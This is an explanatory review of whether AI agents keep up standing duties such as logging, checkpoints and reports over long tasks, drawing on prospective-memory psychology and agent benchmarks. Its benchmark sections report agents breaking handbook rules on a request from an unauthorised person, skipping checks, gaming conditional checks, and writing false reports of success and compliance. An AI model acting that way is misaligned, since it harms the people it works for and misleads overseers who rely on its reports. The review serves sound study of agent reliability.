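# Do AI agents reliably carry out standing background obligations during long tasks?

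## What a standing obligation is

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop in which it calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. People give agents jobs that last for hours, such as rewriting a program or moving a database, and often add instructions to follow during the work, such as keeping a log, saving every half hour or reporting at the end of each stage. An instruction like this is a standing obligation, or duty for short, and the job itself is the primary task. An agent can finish the primary task and leave the log empty, so testing only whether the primary task was done does not show whether the agent carried out its duties.

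### How an agent runs

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent does everything else through its harness (many papers say scaffold), the ordinary software around the model that calls it in a loop, supplies its input and executes its tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness puts together a prompt and sends it to the model, which replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. When the model replies without requesting a tool, the loop stops and control returns to the user.

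In a small example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in one file, which takes four rounds. The model runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the code and the test file, edits the code and reruns the tests, and reports that they pass. Longer jobs work the same way, with dozens or hundreds of tool calls.

The model does nothing between calls, so it can't track time while a command runs. It can get the time only from its prompt or from a tool that returns it. It can act on an obligation only when the harness next calls it, by writing text or requesting a tool. Because a reply without a tool call ends the loop, a progress report sent as plain text in the middle of the job can stop the work unless the model requests its next tool in the same reply.

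The context window is the limited amount of text a model can process at once, counting both input and output. Instructions, tool definitions, earlier messages and every tool result accumulate in it. Requests in Codex are stateless, so the model's server keeps nothing from the last request and the harness sends the whole conversation again each time. Until the window fills, the model still reads the instruction from the first minute of a job in the sixth hour, together with everything that has happened since. When the window fills, the harness replaces the older history with a summary, a step called compaction, which can lose the instruction.

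Standing instructions usually appear in the system prompt, in a policy file, or in the user's first message alongside the job itself. The agent's developer writes the system prompt, and the harness sends it with every request. A policy file is a plain text file in the project folder that the harness loads when a session starts. Policy files are common in programming. Over 60,000 open-source projects use one such format, *AGENTS.md*, according to its home page. The sample file there includes a rule to run the project's tests before every commit, which records a set of changes in the project's history.

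None of these places makes an instruction binding. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the company's coding agent receives its policy file as a user message after the system prompt. The file is "context, not enforced configuration", and strict compliance is not guaranteed. For anything that must happen at a fixed point, Anthropic recommends a hook, which is a command that the harness runs regardless of what the model decides. A hook may well be the better engineering choice, but the duty then no longer belongs to the agent, so its success is not evidence that the agent is reliable.

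### Four conditions

An instruction is a standing obligation if it meets four conditions:

1. Someone gives it once, normally before the work begins.
2. It falls due again and again, or whenever some condition holds. The event, time or state that makes it due is its trigger.
3. Nobody asks for it at that moment.
4. The primary task can succeed without it.

The third condition separates a standing obligation from an ordinary request. If the user types "save now" every half hour, the agent only has to obey the latest message. The fourth explains why neglect is easy to overlook. When an agent writes faulty code, a test fails and the error message appears in its prompt, but skipping a log entry produces no error and doesn't disrupt the next step.

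As a running example, suppose a company wants an agent to move its customer database to a new structure. The migration takes eight hours and consists of 40 changes to the schema (the definition of the database's tables and columns), grouped into 5 phases. At the start, the team tells the agent to log each schema change as it makes it, save a restorable checkpoint every 30 minutes, and send a report after each phase. That adds 40 log entries, 16 checkpoints and 5 reports, or 61 actions that the migration itself does not need. If all goes well, the final database will look the same whether the agent does all 61 or none, but if something breaks in the seventh hour, the team will need the log and the checkpoints.

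The triggers differ in how easily the agent can notice them. A log entry is due because of something the agent has just done, so the cue is in its latest tool result. The end of a phase also results from the agent's own actions, but the agent has to recognise that the phase is over. Nothing in the migration signals that half an hour has passed.

Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, a test in which agents carry out deferred tasks over a simulated week, give a formal version of "due". Let X_t be the set of tasks that are active at step t. The due set is then

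D_t = { τ ∈ X_t : τ is still valid and its condition holds at step t }.

Suppose the agent makes its twelfth schema change two hours and 31 minutes into the migration and has not yet saved the checkpoint due at two hours and 30 minutes. D_t then contains the twelfth log entry and the fifth checkpoint. Once the agent has done both, D_t is empty and it should continue the migration. Acting on an obligation when none is due is also a mistake, called a false alarm.

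### Hard cases

A one-off reminder, such as "Tell me when the backup finishes", meets every condition except the second, so it is a deferred task and not a standing obligation. The memory system in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels each stored intention ONCE or RECURRING. It retires a one-off intention when the agent acts on it and keeps a recurring one pending for the next occasion. Experiments on one-off tasks are still useful because the agent has to notice when to act without being prompted. They can't show whether it will notice the thirtieth occasion, or whether it will mistake the log entry for the twenty-ninth as a record of the thirtieth. Much of the available testing uses one-off tasks. For example, the week of tasks that Liu and Gabriel released has 28 regular tasks and 55 non-regular ones.

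A prohibition is a standing instruction not to do something. Anthropic's sample policy includes one, "Never push directly to main", which protects the main copy of a project. It appears beside "Always run `make lint` before committing", which requires an automatic check of the code. A prohibition resembles a duty in that someone gives it once and it holds all day, but an agent can comply with it by doing nothing. An agent that has lost the instruction not to push still complies as long as nothing in the work leads it to push, whereas an agent that has lost the instruction to log will almost certainly not log.

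Wording can hide the difference between a duty and a prohibition. "Always run the check before committing" is logically the same as "never commit unchecked code". A rule is a duty if following it takes an extra action that the primary task would not otherwise bring about. Running the check is such an action, so the rule is a duty under either wording.

A format rule for every reply, such as "Write all log messages in British English", meets all four conditions, and excluding it would be arbitrary. But it is a limiting case, because the agent is already writing the message when the rule applies, so it doesn't have to notice a separate moment or interrupt other work. Breaking a format rule late in a long session is therefore good evidence that the instruction no longer affects what the agent does, while following it is only weak evidence that the agent would also save a checkpoint at half past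 two.

An instruction to run the tests before finishing falls due only once, at the end, and it serves the primary task directly, since an agent that tests its code is more likely to deliver code that works. It therefore fails the second condition and, in spirit, the fourth. "Run the tests before every commit" is a better candidate because it recurs, and correct code is still correct if nobody tested it. Even then, seeing an agent run tests is weak evidence that it is following the instruction. In Anthropic's four-round example, the agent runs them twice without any standing instruction, because its job was to make them pass. The clearest evidence comes from duties that don't help with the primary task, which is why the migration example uses a log instead of a test suite.

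### Prospective memory in people

Psychologists have studied the human version of this problem for decades under the name prospective memory, which means carrying out an intention at the right later moment without being asked again. Retrospective memory, by contrast, is recalling earlier information when asked. In *Is Time-Based Prospective Remembering Mediated by Self-Initiated Rehearsals?*, Kvavilashvili and Fisher consider the absence of explicit prompts a crucial feature of every prospective task, which is the same as the third condition above.

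*Normal Aging and Prospective Memory* (Einstein and McDaniel, 1990) introduced the standard laboratory method for studying prospective memory. In two experiments, young and old people had to perform an action whenever a target event occurred, and also took three ordinary memory tests. The older people did worse on the ordinary tests but not on the prospective one, and scores on the ordinary tests did not reliably predict scores on the prospective test. Later work found age differences on some prospective tasks, but these results made it hard to treat prospective memory as just another use of ordinary memory ability.

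In *Benefits From Prospective Memory Offloading Depend on Memory Load and Reminder Type*, Peper, Alakbarova and Ball describe a typical experiment of this design. The experimenter tells people to press 7 if they ever see the word "apple". They then judge, as fast as they can, whether each word on a screen has two or three syllables. The main measure is how often they press 7 when "apple" appears. A secondary measure is how much slower or less accurate they are on all the other words than when they do the syllable task alone.

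That task is event-based, because a visible event signals when to act. In a time-based task, people act at a certain time or after an interval. Einstein, McDaniel and colleagues used both kinds in *Aging and Prospective Memory*. They asked people to act every 10 minutes in one experiment and whenever a particular word appeared in another. The first task resembles the checkpoint, and the second resembles the log. Time-based tasks depend more on the person's own initiative. In a 1982 experiment by Harris and Wilkins, which Kvavilashvili and Fisher recount, people watched a two-hour film and had to do something every 3 or 9 minutes, with a clock placed behind them. They checked the clock a little at the start of each interval and most often near the end. Harris and Wilkins called this pattern test-wait-test-exit, in which people check the time, wait if it is too early, check again, and then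 act. They acknowledged that this describes the checking but doesn't explain what prompts a person to turn round. About a third of the viewers said that a clock or a timetable in the film had reminded them.

Most of this work concerns intentions that people carry out once, or on unpredictable cues. Psychologists call a regularly repeated intention, such as taking a daily pill, habitual. Its main difficulty is knowing whether one has already taken the pill today, more than remembering to take it. In *Repetition Errors in Habitual Prospective Memory*, McDaniel, Bugg and colleagues (2009) had people work through twelve 3-minute blocks of other tasks and press a key exactly once in each block. In the later blocks, older adults pressed again by mistake about 16% of the time, against 4% or less for younger adults. Telling older adults to skip the press when in doubt did not reduce these errors,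 but having them put a hand on their head while pressing did, apparently because an odd gesture is easier to remember. More worryingly, in an earlier experiment in the same series, older adults under a heavier load were also more likely than younger ones to miss the press and then report that they had made it.

An agent due to save its ninth checkpoint is in the same position as the person taking pills. It can save the checkpoint twice, skip it because it mistakes the eighth for the ninth, or log a checkpoint that it never saved.

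*Remembering future intentions* (Zuber, 2024) sets out a widely used scheme that divides prospective remembering into four phases: forming the intention, retaining it, initiating it and executing it. In the migration, the agent forms the intention when it reads the instruction about checkpoints and retains it through hours of schema changes. It initiates the intention when it recognises that half an hour has passed, and executes it by saving a usable copy and returning to the work. A missing checkpoint looks the same from outside whichever phase failed, but the remedies differ. For example, repeating the instruction doesn't help an agent that remembers it but can't tell how much time has passed.

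Psychologists disagree about how the initiating phase works. On one theory, associated with Rebekah Smith, people notice a cue only if they keep some attention ready for it, so every intention should slow down whatever else they are doing. Einstein and McDaniel's rival multiprocess framework holds that people sometimes monitor in this way, but that sometimes the cue brings the intention to mind without monitoring. The evidence on slowing is mixed. *Loads and loads and loads*, a 2015 study, cites some experiments in which an added intention slowed people down, and in which those who slowed most also remembered best, and others that found no slowing. The kind of cue seems to matter. Peper and colleagues report that people usually catch a specific word such as "apple" with little disruption to their other task, while "any fruit" disrupts it more and is missed more often.

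That pattern fits the multiprocess view better, since on Smith's theory holding an intention should always worsen performance on the ongoing task. Laboratory studies may also exaggerate how much people monitor. McDaniel, Umanath and colleagues (2015), in *Dual pathways to prospective remembering*, argue that people who know they are in an experiment tend to watch for the cue, which would hide any spontaneous remembering. Recent work is more about when people monitor than whether they do. Valdez and Bugg (2026), in *Is Prospective Memory Monitoring Governed by Dual Processes*, describe monitoring as strategic, with people monitoring more where cues are likely and less elsewhere.

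### Behaviour, not mechanism

An agent can skip a checkpoint even when the instruction to perform it is still in the prompt. The instruction stays there unless compaction removes it, and the model processes it afresh at every call. The record of earlier checkpoints is usually there too, whereas the pill-taker has to rely on memory. Skipping a checkpoint in this case differs from human forgetting, in which an intention formed hours ago does not come to mind.

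The theories of initiation don't apply to models either. In people, monitoring means reserving some attention from a continuous task, and the evidence for it is slower responses to syllables. A model has no time between calls in which to watch for anything. Something inside it may play a similar role during a call, but counting missed checkpoints could not establish that.

The structure of the task carries over from people to agents. A person who has to take a pill and an agent that has to keep a log must both act at the right moment without a reminder, in the middle of other work, and then do it again. The distinctions between event-based and time-based obligations, and between one-time and repeated ones, apply to both because they describe the task. Both can also omit the action, repeat it by mistake, or falsely report having done it. Liu and Gabriel use this shared structure when they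 adapt *Virtual Week*, a board-game test for people, into a week of text for agents.

Explanations and remedies drawn from research on people need to be tested again on models. Peper and colleagues found that an on-screen reminder helped people when it showed both the cue and the action, but not when it showed only one. Those people had to recall the missing half from memory, which a model with the full instruction in its context window does not have to do. Half a reminder might therefore be enough for a model, but only experiments on models can establish whether it is.

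## When a recurring duty counts as done

Suppose the migration has finished and the team reviews what the agent produced. Of the 61 log entries, checkpoints and reports that were due, the team finds 50. It also finds 20 that nobody needed, such as duplicate log entries and checkpoints saved a few minutes after the last one. Whether this agent was reliable depends heavily on the measure. In one benchmark below, the same runs of one model score 86% on one measure and 28% on another.

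### Hits, misses and false alarms

The hit rate is how often the agent performed a duty when it was due, here 50 out of 61 times, or 82%. Needless actions don't lower it, so an agent that wrote every log entry twice and saved every checkpoint twice would still have a hit rate of 100%.

The false-alarm rate is the number of times the agent acted when nothing was due, divided by the number of occasions when nothing was due. Those occasions are hard to count for an agent, because the count depends on how the harness divides the work into calls. If the harness called the model 600 times when nothing was due, 20 false alarms give a rate of 3.3%. If it had split the same work into 6,000 shorter calls, the rate would be 0.3%, even though the team would find the same 20 useless records.

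F1 avoids this problem by leaving out the occasions on which the agent rightly did nothing:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Liu and Gabriel score agents on PM-Bench with F1, which runs from 0 to 1. An agent gets 1 only if it does everything that is due and nothing else. The formula is F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP (true positives) is the number of hits, FP (false positives) the number of false alarms, and FN (false negatives) the number of misses. For the migration, that gives 100 / (100 + 20 + 11) = 0.76.

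F1 counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which they rarely are. Here are four possible runs of the migration:

| Run | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Hit rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The run above | 50 | 11 | 20 | 82% | 0.76 |
| Cautious agent | 38 | 23 | 0 | 62% | 0.77 |
| Everything done twice | 61 | 0 | 61 | 100% | 0.67 |
| One miss | 60 | 1 | 0 | 98% | 0.99 |

The cautious agent has a slightly higher F1 than the first agent but leaves more than twice as many gaps. A team that needs the log to undo a bad change would much prefer the first agent, or even the one that did everything twice. If the duty were to wake an engineer whenever a fault appeared, 61 needless calls in a night would be worse than a few misses.

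Some false alarms occur because a tool fails while the agent is saving a log entry. The agent may not know whether the entry was saved, and may write it again without checking. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) includes tests in which tools sometimes failed. A duplicate effect occurred in 41.3% of the runs in which agents mishandled such a fault.

All of these counts depend on how late a checkpoint can be and still count as a hit. Suppose the agent saves a checkpoint every 32 minutes instead of every 30 during an eight-hour task. The first is two minutes late, the second four, and the third six. A grader who expects a save at each half-hour mark and allows five minutes' grace will count only 3 of the 16 marks as hits: the first two, and the last, because the fifteenth save lands on the eight-hour mark. A grader who reads "every 30 minutes" as a limit on the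 gap between checkpoints, with the same grace, will find nothing wrong. The second reading seems closer to what the team wanted, since a 32-minute gap adds at most two minutes to the work the team could lose.

### The chance of a flawless run

The whole-run pass rate is the share of runs in which the agent met every checked requirement. Of the four hypothetical runs in the table, only "everything done twice" can pass, and only if duplicates don't count against the agent.

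Long runs make this a severe test. If an agent performs each duty independently with probability p, the chance that it performs all N duties is p^N. With p = 0.98 and N = 61, it would complete only about 29% of migrations without a miss, although it would miss only about 1.2 duties in an average run. It would need to perform 98.9% of its duties to get through half of all migrations without a miss, and 99.9% to get through 95% of them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the same kind of illustration for the steps of a task. At 99% per step, the chance of a perfect run drops below half at 69 steps.

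The same paper warns against taking the illustration literally, because errors depend on what came before. Two companies could each run the migration 100 times with a hit rate of 98%, or 122 misses in 6,100 occasions. At the first company, the misses fall at random and about 29 runs are flawless. At the second, the agent loses its instructions at the start of two runs and misses all 61 occasions in each, so the other 98 runs are flawless. If the misses were spread as evenly as possible, every run would have at least one. A hit rate of 98% is therefore compatible with a whole-run pass rate of anything from 0 to 98%.

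The two companies also need different remedies. Having a person look at the log once, an hour into each run, would catch both of the second company's bad runs but would hardly help the first company.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) concludes instead that correlated errors make a long task exponentially more likely to fail. This can't be right if the average error rate stays the same, as the second company shows. The paper's formula also grows without limit as the task gets longer, so for long tasks it can't be a probability. A run stops being flawless at its first miss, so later misses don't affect the whole-run pass rate. If one miss makes the next more likely, the hit rate falls, but the chance of finishing without any miss does not. That chance would fall below p^N if the risk of a miss rose during the run even when nothing had yet gone wrong, for example because the prompt was filling up.

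Decent evidence suggests that errors cluster. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an early coding agent built on GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Hard tasks probably explain part of this drop, since they cause both the first failure and the second. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), model judges reviewed runs in which the agent had made a mistake. In 72.6% of them the agent kept acting without correcting it, and in 69.5% it never recovered to solve the task. Those are mistakes in the primary task, which often become apparent later, whereas an agent that misses a log entry has even less to prompt it to resume logging.

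Pass and fail marks at the end of a run can't show how the risk of failure changes during it. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proves a version of this, showing that end-of-task data can fit both a failure rate that rises within a task and longer tasks that are harder from the start. This problem is easy to avoid for a recurring duty, because each occasion is a separate observation. Recording when the agent performs or misses the duty makes it possible to see whether the misses start at the beginning, build up slowly or begin all at once at some point.

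Failures also cluster on particular tasks, which matters to a company that runs the same job every week. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 business workflows, such as refunds and insurance claims, and ran each workflow 20 times. An attempt passed only if every check on the final records passed. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts. If every workflow had that same chance of success, the model would have succeeded all 20 times on about 0.03% of workflows, but it did so on 47.5%. Kimi K3 did nearly as well on single attempts, at 57.4%, but succeeded all 20 times on only 17.6% of workflows, so a company could depend on it for far fewer jobs.

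### Following an office handbook

The most direct test of whole-run compliance with standing instructions is *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Surge AI, a company that makes training data and tests for AI models. It has 65 office tasks in finance, human resources, insurance, logistics and medical billing, set in ten fictional companies. The agent gets a folder of files and simulated email, chat, calendar and other services, plus a short request such as "handle today's unread emails according to the handbook". The handbook, which is 20 to 124 pages long, defines what the request involves, including who may approve what and when to stop. Each task has its own altered version of the handbook, so a model can't rely on a policy it saw in training.

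Ordinary programs grade the runs, with no model as judge. They check 824 criteria, about 13 per task. Of these, 592 require that something happened and 232 that something did not. One task asks the agent to schedule exit interviews for departing staff. Three of its criteria require the right interviews to be in the calendar at the right times. Another requires the calendar to hold exactly 286 events, the original 283 plus three, so a single extra interview fails the run. The remaining four require the agent to leave the staff roster, the mailbox and the ticket system unchanged. An agent that did nothing would pass those four, and would get half the marks if the grader gave partial credit.

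Panavas and colleagues ran 30 configurations of 20 models, four times on each task. By July 2026, the best configuration, Claude Fable 5 at maximum reasoning effort, passed 36.2% of runs. The best from another developer, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 23.5%, and most leading models passed fewer than 25%. More reasoning raised some models' pass rates by two or three points, but it didn't change GPT-5.5's and it lowered GLM 5.2's.

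In the first round of tests, in June, allowing one failed criterion per run raised Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate from 21.9% to about 46% and GPT-5.5's from 21.5% to about 32%. Agents therefore often did nearly all of a job. But Panavas and colleagues point out that the missed criterion was frequently an approval or a hold, which are the steps a company most needs done.

These figures also allow a rough check on whether the failures were independent. If each of 13 criteria failed independently, a strict score of about 22% would rise to about 57% with one miss forgiven. Both models scored lower than that, GPT-5.5 by 25 points, so its failures were concentrated in the same tasks. Some tasks are harder than others, which alone would produce this pattern, and one wrong decision can also break several rules at once.

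The best score on HANDBOOK.md rose by 16 points between July and November. In the rankings shown alongside *DAYJOB*, Surge AI's set of tests of professional work, Claude Opus 5.5 passes 52.3% of HANDBOOK.md runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 47.7%, Claude Fable 5.1 47.1% and Grok 4.7 44%. The best model still breaks at least one requirement in nearly half its runs.

From reading failed runs, Panavas and colleagues describe four types of failure:

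- *A request overrides the rule.* A university's handbook allowed a dismissal only with written authorisation from one of two named people. A vice president who was neither emailed an order to dismiss someone. GPT-5.5 carried it out in every run they examined. In one it searched for the authorisation, found none and went ahead.
- *The agent makes the check and ignores the result.* Expenses over $5,000 needed a manager's approval. Claude Opus 4.8 found that a junior analyst had approved their own $7,500 expense, then mistook the analyst for the finance controller in its reasoning and cleared it.
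- *The agent skips the check and assumes it passed.* A pharmacy's handbook required lab results less than six months old. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted a result that was one day too old without opening the file, although the date was in the file's name.
- *The final report claims compliance anyway.* Nearly every failed run ended this way.

They attribute all the failures to a handbook's influence on the model fading with distance, but the evidence is thin. They did not vary the distance between reading a rule and applying it, and they don't count how many failures of each type occurred. Fading isn't needed to explain Gemini's skipped check, and GPT-5.5 was still looking for the authorisation when it broke the rule. In its own account of the benchmark, Surge AI offers the expense case as an example of details decaying over the run, but Opus retained the approval rule and lost track of who the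 analyst was. Compaction can't be the cause either, because it did not occur in runs this short, which averaged 17 steps and 30 tool calls.

The benchmark is stronger evidence about whether agents follow a set of rules than about whether they keep repeating a duty. Many of its requirements are conditional duties, as standing obligations are, such as recording a hold in an audit trail whenever a document has expired. But in a typical run no duty comes up as many as thirty times, and the request usually names the handbook, which serves as a kind of reminder.

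*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests agents in conditions closer to a working day. Its 56 simulated nine-hour days each include a company handbook, 15 simulated colleagues, routine responsibilities and a larger project that runs alongside them. A day counts as solved only if the agent meets every responsibility, routine or project-related, and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. The score doesn't separate routine duties from the project, so an agent may fail a day without neglecting a routine duty.

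### Rules for coding agents

*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of score on the same programming runs. It tested eight models from late 2025 on 217 tasks in three commercial coding harnesses, Claude Code, Kilo and Droid. Instructions came from the system prompt, the user, policy files and other documents, and 7,098 yes-or-no checks covered them, about 33 per task. Three models acted as judges.

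The per-check score is the share of applicable checks that the agent passed, averaged over tasks. The eight models scored between 79.75% and 85.64%, so they look nearly the same and fairly good on this measure. The whole-task score counts a task only if the agent passed every applicable check, and on this measure the models scored between 9.66% and 28.11%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest on both.

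Failures clustered in particular tasks here too, and much more strongly. If Opus 4.5 had failed each check independently at its average rate, it would have passed all 33 checks on fewer than 1% of tasks. Even if only 20 checks applied to each task, it would have passed them all on under 5% of tasks, but it actually did so on 28%.

The two scores can rank harnesses differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed more of its checks in Droid than in Claude Code (84.7% against 80.9%) but completed fewer tasks without a violation (7.8% against 16.7%). The per-check score is probably the better guide for a duty like logging, where 39 good entries are useful without the fortieth. If a single violation counts as failure, as with a rule like "never touch the live database", the whole-task score is more useful.

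Ding and colleagues do not score conditional checks whose condition never arose. This is sensible, because an agent that makes no commits has no duty to run a test before one. But, as they acknowledge, an agent can then improve its score by avoiding whatever would trigger a duty. For example, an agent told to log every schema change could combine ten changes into one and write a single entry.

Whole-task scores generally fell as runs got longer, with Opus 4.5 the exception. This is only a correlation, and tasks that take more turns may just be harder. Four models were told which checks they had failed and given another try, and their whole-task scores rose by 7 to 17 points, so they had been able to meet at least some of the requirements they missed. On a small extra set of tasks with contradictory instructions, every model followed the user's message over the project's documentation in at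 least two thirds of cases, so a duty that appears only in a policy file may be the easiest to override.

Newer models still often complete parts of a task without completing the whole, at least in ordinary software work. In *SWE-CoWork*, Xuan (2026) gave eleven models 101 programming assignments with requirements scattered among simulated colleagues. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for new behaviour but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Giving GPT-6 Astra and another model all the requirements at the start raised the share of tests passed by about 16 points but left the share of completed assignments unchanged. These requirements were part of the primary task, but the same arithmetic applies to recurring duties. An intervention can substantially increase how often an agent performs a duty when it is due without increasing the number of runs in which the agent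 never misses it.

### Whether the record is true

So far, a log entry has counted as a hit whether or not it is accurate. But the team needs the log to know what happened to its database, and an entry that describes the wrong change is worse than a missing one, because a gap can prompt someone to look. Suppose five of the agent's 50 hits are false. Each becomes both a miss, because the correct entry is absent, and a false alarm, because the agent wrote an incorrect one. The hit rate falls from 82% to 74%, and F1 from 0.76 to 0.69.

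*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,115 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects, and compared the agent's final message with the harness's log of its tool calls. On average, the message referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions.

A summary has to leave most things out, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Because they matched each claim to at most one action, even a claim such as "updated all twelve handlers", a perfect four-claim report could cover at most 7% of 59 actions. The 9% figure therefore mainly measures how short the reports are. The same is true of the finding that a model given only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log.

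The figure does show that a final summary can't replace a log. If the agent in the migration skips its 40 log entries and ends with a good four-sentence summary, the team still has no log. Brevity wasn't a sign that something had gone wrong, either, since reports in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions.

The researchers' evidence on whether agents' reports are true is less complete but more worrying. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched through the test files and never run them. In another, it reported pushing its changes to the remote copy of the project, but the log contained no push. To measure how common this was, the researchers had a model check claims against logs, but the model accepted too many. It accepted 66 claims in a sample of 99, while a person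 accepted only 36, so the researchers draw no conclusion from the model's overall figure of 35.3% unsupported. The person's 63 rejections can't be used to estimate a rate either, because the sample left out the easy claims that simple rules could match. An unsupported claim may also be true, since the tests may have passed in an earlier session.

Controlled experiments give firmer numbers. In Xuan's assignments, 31% of the requirements that agents reported as completed failed their tests. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* found overclaiming in 27.4% of runs across 16 models on plain versions of its tasks, and in 61.4% when the tasks combined several hazards, such as tool faults and planted instructions. In most runs with a wrong result, the agent also reported success. Agents are thus most likely to make a false report when something has gone wrong and the team most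 needs an accurate one.

The failures in HANDBOOK.md show how convincing such reports can be. After submitting the expired lab result, Gemini reported that it had processed the case "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure". GPT-5.5 described the unauthorised dismissal as completing required actions. Opus 4.8 sent the real finance controller a message saying that every expense over $5,000 had documented approval. That message went to the right person and covered the right subject, so a grader who checked only that it was sent would have counted it as a success. Panavas and colleagues call the agent's account of itself the least reliable output of a run.

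Opus had confused two people and reported what it had concluded in its reasoning, so the false reports don't necessarily mean the agents were lying. The cause matters when the team chooses a remedy, but the controller was misinformed either way.

### Late, back-filled, incomplete and false records

A late record is one the agent makes after it was due, without hiding the delay. If the agent logs its twelfth schema change after making the fourteenth, the log is behind for a few minutes and then catches up. The only risk is that a crash before it catches up would leave changes unrecorded.

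A back-filled record is one that the agent skipped at the time and wrote later. An agent might make all 40 changes, notice the empty log in the eighth hour and write 40 entries at once. If the tool results are still in its context window, the entries may all be correct. But the team had no log until then, and if the agent gives each entry the time of the change instead of the time of writing, the log will look as if it had been kept throughout. The agent might also record what it planned instead of what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its final report resembled the plan instead of its actions. Their measure is coarse, since it compares only the order of broad types of action, such as reading and writing. But an agent that back-fills in this way could well log a change that it had planned and then dropped.

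An incomplete record is accurate but leaves out details needed for its purpose. "Changed the orders table" may be enough for a progress report, but someone who has to reverse the change needs to know what the table looked like before. A false record states something that did not happen, such as a checkpoint that the agent never saved.

A single score doesn't show whether entries were missing, late or wrong. Suppose an agent must log 40 changes as it makes them. It logs 34 on time, adds four at the end and never logs the other two. Three of the 34 on-time entries name the wrong column. The agent scores 95% (38 of 40) if every entry counts, 85% (34 of 40) if only on-time entries count, and 78% (31 of 40) if entries must be both on time and correct.

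Graders that check only the final state, as the programs in HANDBOOK.md do, can't tell a log kept throughout the job from one written in the last minute. To tell them apart, the harness has to record when each entry reached the file, because the agent can write any time it likes in the entry itself. Checkpoints are harder to back-fill, because once the migration has moved on, the database as it stood at two hours and 30 minutes may no longer exist to be copied. But a checkpoint file with the right name and time may still be empty or damaged, so the team has to try restoring it.

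## Knowing an instruction and acting on it unprompted

Suppose the agent never saved the checkpoint due two and a half hours into the migration. This could be a retention failure, in which the agent no longer had the instruction, perhaps because the harness had replaced the start of the conversation with a summary that left it out. Or it could be an initiation failure, in which the instruction was still in the prompt but the agent kept changing the schema without saving a checkpoint.

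To find out which happened, the team could copy the conversation up to that moment and ask the copy how often it should save. Using a copy avoids reminding the agent in the real run. A correct answer would show that the agent hadn't forgotten the instruction. It wouldn't show that the agent thought of the instruction at two and a half hours and then ignored it, because the question reminds the copy of the instruction and the agent had no such reminder during the migration.

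### Recall and action on the same conversation

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant acts unprompted on something the user said earlier, and whether it can recall that fact when asked. In one conversation, the user mentions at 10:27 that they will share their screen in a client meeting. The conversation moves to other things, and at 11:12 the user says that their part is done and that they will open their bank account. The assistant passes if it warns them to stop sharing first. A matched question tests recall of the earlier fact. For a user who left a laptop charger in a conference room, the question is "Where did you put the laptop charger?"

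The benchmark has 1,265 tasks built from 488 scenarios. They cover things the user might leave behind or leave running, appointments, rules the user has set for themselves, work that an interruption has suspended, and temporary shortcuts in code, such as a disabled permission check that is about to go live. The conversations average 2,500 tokens (tokens are the word fragments in which models count text, and 100,000 of them make roughly 75,000 English words). Each scenario comes in up to three versions:

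- In the *clean* version, the trigger arrives alone.
- In the *overloaded* version, the same message ends with an unrelated request, such as how long a rent payment takes to clear.
- In the *negative control*, the user has already dealt with the risk or stays within the rule, so the assistant should not bring it up. Scenarios about appointments and interrupted work have no such version.

Zhang and colleagues discarded scenarios where GPT-4.1 gave the right warning after seeing only the trigger, or failed to give it after seeing only the original remark and the trigger. They also kept a recall question only if a model could answer it from the full conversation. High scores on short conversations are therefore partly a result of this filtering, and the change in scores as conversations grow is more informative.

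The clean conversations were padded with unrelated dialogue, up to 100,000 tokens. GPT-4o answered at least 98% of the recall questions correctly at every length. It gave the warning over 90% of the time when it saw only the remark and the trigger, but under 40% of the time at 100,000 tokens. The recall questions and the triggers followed identical conversations, so a loss of the information can't explain the drop.

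Length alone doesn't explain the decline either. GPT-4o warned the user in only 63% of the clean tasks at the ordinary length of 2,500 tokens, so much of its decline came before any padding. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of 50-turn conversations, also suggests that an instruction's age matters apart from the conversation's length. Models followed even a single constraint from the first message less well as the conversation went on, but their scores returned to about the starting level whenever the user replaced the old constraints with new ones.

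The fall was also much steeper in some models than in others. Between 2,500 and 40,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 fell from 73% to 51% on the clean tasks, while GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort fell only from 98% to 93%. Reasoning alone didn't prevent the decline, since a reasoning version of the open model Qwen3-235B fell from 96% to 44% over the full range of lengths.

Performance barely declined on one group of tasks, in which the user set a rule and later tried to break it, such as by ordering an 85-dollar sushi platter after setting a 50-dollar limit on any takeaway. GPT-4o still objected about 90% of the time at 100,000 tokens. In that group, the trigger nearly always repeats words from the rule. GPT-4o's warnings fell sharply in the groups about belongings, appointments and interrupted work, where over 94% of triggers share no content word with the earlier remark. If agents behave the same way,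 an agent running the migration should be more likely to keep up the log than the checkpoints, because "log each schema change" shares its words with the work itself. TriggerBench doesn't test this directly, because its assistants have no tools and no task of their own to carry out.

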